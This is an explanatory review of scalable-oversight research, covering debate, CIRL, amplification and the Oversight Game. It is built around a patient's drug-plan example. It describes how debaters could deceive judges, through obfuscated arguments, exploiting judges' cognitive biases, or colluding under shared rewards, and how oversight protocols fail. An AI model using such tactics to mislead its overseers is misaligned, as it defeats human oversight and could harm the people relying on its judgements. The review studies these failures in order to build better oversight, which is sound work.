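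Another participant in the discussion, who supported this separation, distinguished two kinds of hard question. Some questions, in technical subjects as well as philosophy, have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and a good debate protocol should help with these. Others, which in this participant's view include ethics, have no existing answer to find, so people have to deliberate about what they want. Choosing the wrong form of deliberation could waste most of the future's value, but the participant considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

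The separation is sensible for a research assistant choosing how to store data, but it is harder to maintain for the patient's plan. Whether a drug is safe enough depends on both how often it causes harm and how much harm the patient would accept, and debaters arguing about the whole plan would keep returning to the second question.

### Whether the other methods would supply the missing premises

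Buhl and colleagues mention amplification as an alternative to debate, but they do not assess whether adding it or CIRL would strengthen their case. The assessment below is therefore an inference from how the methods work.

Amplification would give limited help with exploration. A model that learns by imitation is given the team's answer as its target, so it does not have to find it by trial and error. But imitation cannot extract information that the model has and the team lacks, such as the critic's password. In theory CIRL would help more, because a robot that shares the human's reward gains nothing by withholding useful information. However, this assumes that training has produced such a robot, which the exploration guarantee was meant to help establish.

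Neither cooperative inverse reinforcement learning nor amplification solves debate's problem of obfuscated arguments. The flaw hidden in such an argument usually concerns facts or reasoning, so learning a person's priorities would not reveal it. Amplification could in principle examine every branch of the argument, but debate follows a single path to avoid that much work.

Both methods could improve human input in some cases. Steiner asked why anyone needs debate if human input is already good, and one of the paper's authors gave two reasons: people can assess flaws that they would not have found, and they need to judge only one small claim. Amplification offers similar benefits. By supplying what this patient wants, which no expert judge knows, CIRL could extend the system to some of the value questions that the safety case excludes. It would not help her if she had not yet worked out what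 she wanted, which is the situation that concerns Dai. Neither method would necessarily remove a bias in her judgement. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

Whether the low-stakes premise holds depends mostly on where people use the system. An AI that had learned to ask before acting, as in CIRL, would make fewer serious mistakes, but a dangerous drug combination could still kill a patient before retraining corrected the error.

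Combining imperfect methods helps less when they make the same mistakes. Buhl and colleagues suggest that independent arguments could support a decent safety case even if each has flaws. A year later, three of those four researchers, writing with Bowkis, gave more attention to the danger that such arguments are not independent. They point out that copies of an AI share training and data, human reviewers share biases, and existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine evidence whose errors are related. The same concern applies to combining CIRL, debate and amplification. If each missed 10% of dangerous plans independently, one such plan in a thousand would get past all three. If they relied on the same doctor and the same model, and so missed the same plans, one in ten would.

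## Should the AIs compete or cooperate?

Debate and CIRL are hard to combine because debaters earn reward by beating each other, whereas a CIRL robot shares the human's reward.

In the patient's case, a debater that has called the new drug safe will lose if it admits that the drug interacts with her heart medicine. A CIRL robot that knew about the interaction would tell her. But if two AIs shared a reward for reaching agreement, neither would gain by mentioning the interaction. A combined system therefore needs a rule for when its AIs should oppose each other.

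### Learning what the judge will accept

Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, drops this assumption. The debaters know a list of standards the judge might be using, but have to work out the right one from her verdicts. Training lasts for T rounds, and each round has four steps:

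1. The debaters receive a question.
2. One debater, the Proposer, answers yes or no.
3. The Proposer defends the answer and the other debater, the Responder, attacks it.
4. The judge announces a verdict, but nobody reveals the true answer.

If the Proposer gives the true answer, some line of argument will always win, whatever the Responder says. The Proposer may not know which one. Lechner and colleagues measure performance in three ways:

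- A **mistake** is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false. M is the number of mistakes.
- A **loss** is a round in which the verdict goes against a debater. Exactly one debater loses each round, so the two totals, Lᴾ and Lᴿ, add up to T.
- **Regret** counts only avoidable losses. The Responder cannot avoid losing when the Proposer gives the true answer with an irrefutable argument. If this happens in U rounds, the Responder's regret is Lᴿ − U. A Proposer that knew the judge's standard would never lose, so its regret is just Lᴾ.

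Low regret on both sides guarantees few mistakes. The Proposer makes no mistakes in the U irrefutable rounds, so

M ≤ T − U = Lᴾ + (Lᴿ − U),

which is the sum of the two regrets. Low losses give no such guarantee, as a small example shows.

Suppose the question in every round is whether the same drug is safe, and the Proposer can cite either a dosing table or a leaflet. One document is decisive, meaning that if the Proposer cites it, the judge reaches the true answer whatever the Responder says. If the Proposer cites the other, the judge adopts the Responder's answer. The Proposer knows neither the true answer nor which document is decisive, so it has four combinations of answer and document to try. It picks one at random, keeps it until it loses, and then discards it.

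If the Proposer starts with the right combination, the Responder loses all T rounds whatever it does, so always agreeing with the Proposer is as good as any other strategy for minimising the Responder's worst-case loss. But with a Responder that always agrees, if the Proposer starts with the false answer and the indecisive document, which happens a quarter of the time, the judge accepts the answer and the Proposer never changes it. The average number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4, or 25 in 100 rounds.

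A Responder that minimises regret always contradicts the Proposer. Each of the three wrong combinations then loses the first time the Proposer tries it. The Proposer tries an average of 1.5 of them before finding the right one, so it makes at most that many mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

This result does not count against competition, because the damage comes from a Responder that fails to oppose the Proposer. In any single round, that Responder would do at least as well by contradicting the Proposer. The example shows that real opposition can be indistinguishable from none under a poor measure of success.

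### An example that favours cooperation

Lechner and colleagues give another example in which even low-regret opponents can fail. It has one special question and an endless supply of ordinary ones. Nobody knows the answer to the special question at first, but the judge always rules on it correctly. The debaters know that the answer to every ordinary question is "no", but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will withstand attack, and the right choice varies unpredictably from question to question.

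Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They answer "no" to the ordinary questions, guess once on the special question, and remember the verdict.

A competing Proposer can expect to lose half the time on new ordinary questions, because it has to guess which argument will hold up. No strategy can therefore guarantee an average of fewer than T/2 losses over T rounds in the worst case. A Proposer that always guesses randomly on the special question also loses only half its rounds on average, so it counts as optimal. If every round asks the special question, it makes an average of T/2 mistakes.

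Lechner and colleagues prove that one optimal pair of opponents fails to learn here, but not that all such pairs fail, so their proof does not support describing this as a case in which opponents cannot learn. A Proposer that remembered the verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. Ordinary training would probably favour it, since it would win every later round on the special question. The example does show that a good worst-case score does not guarantee that competing debaters will learn.

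### When some verdicts are wrong

Cooperation does not protect the debaters from an unreliable judge. To measure the effect, Lechner and colleagues first define a "debate learning dimension", d, as the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without randomising when every verdict follows the judge's true standard. They then allow k verdicts to be wrong.

Suppose the question is whether a patient has a rare allergy that only one of 20 tests can reveal, and the debaters can present two tests per round. If she has no allergy, every verdict is "no". Presenting all the tests takes ten rounds. Debaters who alternate between answering "yes" and "no" make five mistakes in those rounds, and here d is 5.

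Now suppose the judge wrongly says "no" the first ten times she should say "yes". To rule out the allergy, the debaters have to present each test 11 times. This takes 110 rounds and leads to 55 mistakes if they keep alternating. Lechner and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, any strategy can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d (here, k times d is 50). This result must also apply to competing debaters, since cooperating debaters could copy anything that competing debaters do.

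A low rate of wrong verdicts can therefore cause many false answers. With 100 possible tests, d is 25, and making 1% of the verdicts wrong can make about a quarter of the answers false. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the error rate would eventually approach 1%.

There is also an upper limit, because cooperating debaters can keep their average number of mistakes to 16kd or fewer by running 4k copies of the best error-free strategy. The copies vote on the answer, but one randomly chosen copy supplies the arguments and only that copy learns the verdict, so ten wrong verdicts can mislead at most ten of the 40 copies. The method requires knowing in advance how many verdicts might be wrong, and its guarantee is loose, allowing an average of 800 mistakes in the allergy example.

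In another example, the judge is right for three of the four possible combinations of arguments on each question. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. But if a third of the verdicts are wrong whatever the debaters argue, a verdict is right only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the time. It then gives the debaters no information, and they can do no better than chance. These patterns of error are deliberately unfavourable, and milder human errors may do less harm.

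### What would make the debaters cooperate?

Lechner and colleagues define debaters as cooperating when they jointly try to minimise mistakes, with the Responder arguing in good faith. They conclude that training AIs to cooperate deserves more attention. But oversight is supposed to produce AIs that try to avoid mistakes, so the model assumes much of the solution.

A shared reward helps only if it rewards the right behavior. Trainers cannot reward the debaters for avoiding mistakes, because nobody sees the true answers, so they can only reward the judge's verdicts. Suppose both debaters earned a point whenever the judge accepted the Proposer's answer. In the drug example, the Responder would then do best by always agreeing, which is the strategy that leads to at least T/4 mistakes.

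*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that the zero-sum reward is critical to debate and that modifications which seem helpful may break it. The usual worry is that debaters with a common interest will collude against the judge. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposed non-zero-sum rewards. A critic replied that these could allow stable outcomes other than honesty, and that debate might no longer be able to settle PSPACE problems. The proposal's author eventually conceded that the rewards' claimed benefit depended on strange assumptions, under which debate would probably fail anyway.

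More recent studies claim an advantage for cooperation. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove that collaborative debaters, whose objective is to give the judge as much information about the truth as possible, do at least as well as competitive ones. However, they define the performance of competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and that of collaborative debate by its best, which favours collaboration.

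In one set of experiments, pairs of language models looked for errors in another model's answers. They were scored on a 100-point scale that gives extra weight to catching errors. Across four pairings, the models scored 12 to 37 points higher when told to collaborate than when told to compete. Their scores when told to collaborate were less than 3 points higher than when told to reach a consensus.

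Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method on 620 expert-level questions where two models disagreed and one was right. The models look for the exact point of disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. Weak AI judges chose correctly 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

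The judges contributed little to this result. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. With stronger judges, debate scored about 3 or 4 points higher than the collaborative method. Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honest, and warn of "agreement traps" in which both settle on a false answer.

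Both studies support asking well-behaved models to cooperate, but neither tested what models learn when training rewards cooperation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports benefits from having an opponent during training.

### Sharing a reward with the human

An AI could also compete with other AIs while cooperating with the person it serves. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when such an AI should ask for help. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees, so she cannot stop the AI if it chooses to act.

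Their main guarantee has two conditions. One is that the game is a "Markov potential game", which means that a single shared function, Φ, tracks what either player gains by changing strategy. If πᴬ and πᴴ are the strategies of the AI and the human, their expected returns are

Vᴬ = Φ(πᴬ, πᴴ) + Uᴬ(πᴴ)

Vᴴ = Φ(πᴬ, πᴴ) + Uᴴ(πᴬ),

where each player's U depends only on what the other does. The other condition is that Uᴴ does not fall when the AI acts instead of asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Then, if switching from asking to acting benefits the AI, it cannot harm the human. The AI gains only if Φ rises, and Uᴴ does not fall, so Vᴴ cannot fall either.

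The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, but this makes the guarantee true by definition. Overman and Bayati use a reward that subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If any pair of strategies is completely safe, then some safe pair needs the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety.

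In the paper's grid-world test, the penalty is 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring later steps, asking is worthwhile if the action has more than a 0.2/50 = 0.4% chance of being unsafe. The guarantee weakens quickly if the players' rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward may differ from a common one by up to κ per step, the human could lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 40 points, nearly as much as the penalty for one unsafe action.

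Overman and Bayati also trained two copies of a language model on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. But the other copy played the human, and the designers had decided in advance which steps were risky.

Debate suits this division of labour because The Oversight Game covers when to call on the human, and debate could help her decide what to do once called. The Oversight Game does not cover learning her values, and someone still has to specify which actions are unsafe. If nobody knows about the drug interaction, the AI will learn to go ahead without asking.

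#### The cost of learning to cooperate

A shared reward does not guarantee that the players understand each other. Lechner and colleagues treat cooperating debaters as one learner, so neither debater has to work out what the other means. In the repeated assistance games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human and the assistant have to learn what the other means as they play. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies.

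Their algorithms avoid searching them all by using diminishing returns, because a new response adds less value if the assistant already has a good one. The total reward over T rounds is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players agree in advance on a code for signalling strategies, the shortfall grows roughly as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring other factors, the code reduces the shortfall from 1,000 to 100. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different, are equal.

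The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- The sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can change it.
- The assistant sees the reward after every round.
- The human follows a prescribed algorithm, which plans for both players and changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

A patient would not follow such an algorithm, and her preferences may change as she talks to the AI. She may also be unable to say how good a decision was if she cannot judge its medical consequences. Debate could help her score decisions more accurately, but the theorem does not cover scores that are sometimes wrong.

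### Competing about facts and cooperating about values

AIs could compete over factual claims but share the human's reward when they ask about her values. Two debaters would argue over whether the drugs interact, and an assistant rewarded for her wellbeing would ask how she weighs comfort against time. A limited search found no proposal for this design. The closest plans described earlier either leave value questions out of the debate or encourage AIs to ask about preferences, but none rewards the two jobs separately.

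The split would probably not be clean. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that people's values are entangled with so many facts that no one can fully separate the two. For example, whether a side effect is "mild" depends both on what it does and on how much the patient minds. A debater losing the factual argument could also try to have the question reclassified as one about values, so the design would need someone to rule on which questions are factual.

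A more modest version would limit the debate to the consequences of each choice. In the earlier example of plans A and B, debaters could argue about how long the patient would live and how many days she would spend in hospital under each plan, but not about which plan is better. She would then choose, and the assistant would learn from her choice.

This would keep the debaters' reward separate from her preferences, but someone would still have to decide which consequences to debate. If the list leaves out her grandchild's wedding, she could choose the wrong plan even if both debaters are honest about every number. The assistant would therefore have to ask what matters to her before the debate as well as after it, and perhaps again when the debate turns up a consequence nobody had considered.

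## What kinds of human error can the combination tolerate?

An assistant can learn from the patient's choices only if those choices reveal what she wants. But she may misread a figure, agree with whoever spoke last or misunderstand what she is choosing. CIRL, debate and amplification each tolerate some human mistakes, but different ones, and a system that combined them would have to cope with every kind.

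### Three pictures of a fallible person

Designers who want CIRL to allow for mistakes usually model the human as Boltzmann-rational, which treats her errors as random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeated mistakes in one direction bias any inference that relies on this model. Suppose the patient values plan B one unit above plan A. Under the model, someone with her values picks B 73% of the time, and someone with the opposite values picks it 27% of the time. If she picks A in ten conversations because she always hears the case for A last, the robot multiplies its odds that she prefers A by about 22,000.

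*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the model also assumes she knows exactly how good each option is. The paper considers a weaker assumption, that a person's choices improve until her average regret approaches zero. An observer can then learn which action she prefers in each situation, but generally learns nothing about how the other options compare. The assistant might learn that the patient prefers plan B without learning how many days in hospital she would accept for another month of life.

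In debate, the verdict depends on how the judge answers one small claim, and training rewards debaters for steering towards claims she will misjudge in their favour. In amplification, people answer the small questions at the ends of the tree, and no opponent steers them towards mistakes. A 1% error rate across the 15,625 answers in a six-round tree would produce about 156 errors. Most might barely affect the final summary, but a single missed drug interaction might reverse it.

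Repetition helps only with random errors. A doctor who misreads one table in ten at random can read each table three times and take the majority answer, which lowers her error rate to 2.8%. If a confusing layout causes the misreading, she will probably make the same mistake all three times.

Some of the errors people make when judging debates are systematic. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read an AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a bias by, for example, padding its speeches, adding jargon or relying on logical fallacies. This side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the suspect. On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

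The researchers had told the AIs to argue this way, so the study does not show that training would produce such tactics. They also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which may have made the effect larger. People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence of bias, because there were only four stories and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the gap may exist because some stories were easier.

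### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

A designer might hope to learn the patient's biases from her behaviour along with her values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns her values into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is then

π = p(R).

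Even an observer who can predict everything she does still has to split π into p and R. For example, two very different patients would both choose the plan with less time in hospital:

- One dislikes hospital and always picks the best option by her own values.
- One likes hospital and always picks the worst option by her own values.

If a planner and a reward function fit a person's behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward function. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Acting cautiously does not protect an AI that cannot rule any of these reward functions out. Whatever it does, its shortfall under at least one of them will be at least half the largest shortfall possible.

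Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one. An even simpler explanation is that the patient values doing exactly what she does. A realistic account would have to specify each of her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate or for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is more complex, but they support this only with qualitative arguments.

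They conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It cannot learn these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Combining the three methods would not remove the need for normative assumptions. If the AI asks the patient what she wants, her answer is more behaviour to interpret. Relying on careful deliberation, as debate and amplification do, is itself a normative assumption. It is easier to defend than a complete model of her biases, but it still needs limits, because even the order of the questions can change what people say they value.

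### Letting a debater overwrite some answers

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving proposed a way to design a debate so that its conclusion might survive the judge's mistakes. He wanted to rely less on the safety case's premise that human input is good. He assumes only that people answer all but a small fraction ε of questions correctly, and nobody needs to know which answers are wrong.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Irving adds two rules:

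1. Bob chooses a test that marks certain questions for rejection. If someone draws a question at random from an agreed distribution, the chance that Bob's test marks it must be no more than ε.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any ε-fraction of the answers. Bob in effect represents the worst errors that people could make within that limit, so if Alice can beat him, her win does not depend on which of those errors they actually make.

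Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's case for the new drug depends on one person's reading of the dosing table, Bob marks that question and wins. If she has 11 separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient alone, he cannot remove them all. The rule therefore favours conclusions with plenty of independent support and rejects some true ones that lack it.

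This could be a problem for a system that also learns values. The only evidence of how the patient weighs comfort against time may be her answer to one question, and Bob could overwrite that answer. A combined system would have to ask her the question in many different ways or exempt such answers from the rule.

Bob could not write out the whole test if there were many possible questions. Irving's solution is to save a copy of the model playing Bob before the debate begins. This copy, which he calls Cliff, decides whether Bob may overwrite a particular answer, then returns to its saved state, so its decisions stay consistent throughout the debate. Checking a random sample of questions shows whether Cliff would let Bob overwrite too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to build the test up gradually during a debate. If the debaters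 have limited computing power, the rule can guard only against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

Even if these problems were solved, the rule would protect the conclusion of a debate but not the learning that comes before it, where a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes.

### The questions that debaters steer towards

A human error rate is informative only if we know which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which consists of the questions that trained debaters put to them. Suppose a doctor gets 1% of ordinary medical questions wrong. If the debaters learn to steer half their debates towards the questions she gets wrong, she will be wrong in half the debates.

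The overwriting rule can handle this case if developers know the natural distribution and use it to set Bob's limit, because Bob can then mark every question the doctor gets wrong. If developers use the induced distribution instead, those questions make up half the total, and Bob can mark only a fiftieth of them. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters. They have more reason to trust people's answers on natural questions, but may not know how often each of those questions comes up.

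In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many important questions have no known answers to check people against. Irving replied that where people become more accurate with more time and expertise, developers could use the better answers to estimate the error rate, provided they know the distribution. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this was not a great solution, since it bases the safety margin on what keeps the system useful.

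Dai also doubted that many true statements would survive the rule. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of those about all programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply did not address this example. The same problem could arise in a debate about a patient with a very rare combination of illnesses, because few ordinary medical questions would bear on her case.

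Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a richer account of error, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. Dai had made a related point about philosophy, where people who accept a wrong idea are often hard to talk out of it. One such idea could affect the answers to many related questions, so a small ε would be unrealistic for philosophy.

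### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Irving's rule is meant to make mistaken answers harmless. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to learn from them instead. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it. Ordinary reward learning would treat their approval as a preference for the hand's actual position, but an AI that knew what they believed could infer that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

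Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. In simplified notation, let

- fᵢ be how strongly feature i is present in what the AI actually did;
- bᵢ be how strongly the person believes it is present;
- rᵢ be how much she values it.

The true value of the behaviour and the score that she gives it are then

true value = Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢ

her score = Σᵢ bᵢ rᵢ.

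Both sums use the same values rᵢ. If designers know her beliefs, they can work out these values from her scores and apply them to what really happened.

Suppose the evaluator thinks that the hand grasped the ball but scratched the table, and scores the clip 6. That score fits a grasp worth 10 and a scratch worth −4, but also a grasp worth 8 and a scratch worth −2. She thinks that the hand in the next clip grasped the ball without scratching anything, and scores that clip 10, so a grasp must be worth 10 and a scratch −4. This inference holds even if the hand in the second clip was only in front of the ball, in which case the AI should value that clip at 0.

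Designers can recover the value of every possible behaviour if and only if each behaviour's features are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person believed she was seeing. They do not need a separate value for every feature. For example, if a grasp always came with a scratch, they would only need to know that the two together are worth 6.

The result requires a complete description of the person's beliefs, and nobody has even a full list of the features people use. Lang and Forré therefore also consider broader models that can represent every set of values and scores the true model allows. They suggest building one from a large AI model, whose internal representations might translate into human concepts. The work is theoretical, and this last proposal is preliminary.

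A model of the person's beliefs could connect value learning with assisted judgement. In the earlier example, the patient picked plan A because she thought both plans meant twenty days in hospital. An AI with a correct model of her beliefs would learn only that she prefers twelve months of life to nine when the time in hospital is equal, not that she cares little about hospital stays. If she learned about the sixty days from a debate, her choice would show how she weighs time in hospital against length of life. If the debate left some of her false beliefs uncorrected, the belief model would still help to interpret her choice.

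Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because Lang and Forré assume that designers know everything about how a person gives feedback except her values, and that is itself a strong normative assumption. Their formula also attributes all her mistakes to her beliefs about what happened. If the order of speeches changes her choice but not those beliefs, no fixed set of values can explain both choices.

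### People and AI models as judges

Many experiments on debate use an AI model in place of a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

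The study had 507 human participants across five versions of the experiment. Each person chose a statement before and after the discussion, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. In one version, called consultancy, a single AI argued for its assigned statement and answered the participant's questions. The researchers did not plant any beliefs in the AI judges in the table.

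| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

The changes for consultancy and Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. For people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92, p = 0.028). But because the group began below 50%, people who gave up their old beliefs and guessed would also have improved. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. This is good evidence that debate can weaken false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads individuals to the truth.

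Voting looks more promising, though it cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human error, suggests testing whether confidence weighting, crowds and discussion improve human feedback. In the study by Carro and colleagues, a vote weighted by confidence gave the highest accuracy, while discussion after the debate did not improve it. Keeping only individual judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded more than 70% of them.

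The AI judges probably did worse partly because they already knew many of the facts, so they learned little from the debate. Debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judges could not see, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every method tested.

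An AI judge is therefore a doubtful substitute for a person. If it can already answer the questions correctly, its results do not show whether debate would help someone who can't. People may gain accuracy from debates that make a small model such as Gemma less accurate, and they may be misled by arguments that a model resists. Experiments that train debaters with an AI judge, such as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are useful for studying training, but researchers would need to show people some of the same debates before applying the results to human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suitably limits its claim to whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers, and does not test whether the full safety case holds.

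### Judging AI safety research

A substitute judge is especially hard to check when there are no agreed answers. This matters for the safety case for debate, which concerns an AI that does AI research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, the best result among the models tested in August 2026. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

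Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. Debaters trained against such a judge could learn to exploit both biases.

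*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would succeed. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *rTaste* (2026) instead compares AI agents' expectations with the results of experiments they proposed themselves. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at writing them, and there was no evidence that the experiment they preferred was better than the first one they had written.

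The researchers disagreed with each other on 23% of pairs, which suggests how large ε might have to be. If every pair has a right answer, at least one of two people who disagree must be wrong, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%, even though Baig and colleagues had selected pairs with a clear preference. To allow for that many errors, Irving's protocol would have to let Bob overwrite about one answer in nine, and few arguments about research would be likely to survive that. The error rate might be lower if people judged small claims instead of whole proposals, but only if someone could divide the proposals into such claims without losing what makes them good or bad.

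## Can a hard judgement be split into parts that people can check?

Many people who couldn't judge whether a two-hundred-page treatment plan is safe could check one of its doses against a dosing table. Amplification and recursive debate both depend on splitting large questions into small ones like this. In amplification, a bad split leads to a bad answer. In recursive debate, the debaters repeatedly split a claim and argue over one of its parts. The judge sees only one path through the tree that Irving and colleagues describe, and that path is good evidence about the rest only if the debaters can find the branch that contains the error.

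A combined design also carries this risk. In Hubinger's joint training procedure, a question that splits badly would weaken the arguments, the objections and the verdict. CIRL would learn the wrong values from judgements distorted by a bad split, even though CIRL itself does not require anyone to split a question.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who could not easily solve them. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something vague and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the researchers added a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement and had to answer questions about it.

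They found no rule that stopped one tactic, the obfuscated argument. An obfuscated argument has many steps, at least one of them false, and neither debater can feasibly find the false step, even though both may know that the conclusion is wrong.

For example, a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two very large primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a product is prime. It divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows from the primality test that one of these ten claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which one. If the debaters keep dividing each range into ten, then after six rounds in total there are a million ranges, and only one contains a factor.

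Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on finding factors. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. The method is to choose a subclaim that nobody can settle and build on it. Suppose a debater wants to defend the false claim that the patient's plan is safe. It makes two claims:

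- Her liver clears the new drug quickly.
- If her liver clears the new drug quickly, the plan is safe.

Only one of the two claims is false. If her liver is slow, it is the claim about her liver, and if her liver is quick, it is the claim that this makes the plan safe. The debater can split both claims again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, of which one is false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of finding it. Usually, every claim she checked would be correct, just as in a long, honest argument.

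Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. This requires either that the argument is small enough or that it would take many flaws to overturn it. In the complexity analogy, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces what debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, roughly the class of questions whose whole argument is short enough to write out and check. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no argument this short or robust.

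Amplification has an equivalent problem. Barnes told a reader that a person may split a question into parts that the model does not know how to answer. Nobody can then reliably tell the resulting tree of questions from a good one without working through all of it. Another reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that its opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but warned that an expert's suspicion may rest on experience that is hard to justify in a debate.

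### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided obfuscation in an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, by giving up recursion. One debater writes out the complete argument, down to steps that a person can judge. The other looks for an error and points to one step, which is the only one the person judges. But the argument can be very long. If every claim splits into ten parts over six levels, the debater has to write out a million steps.

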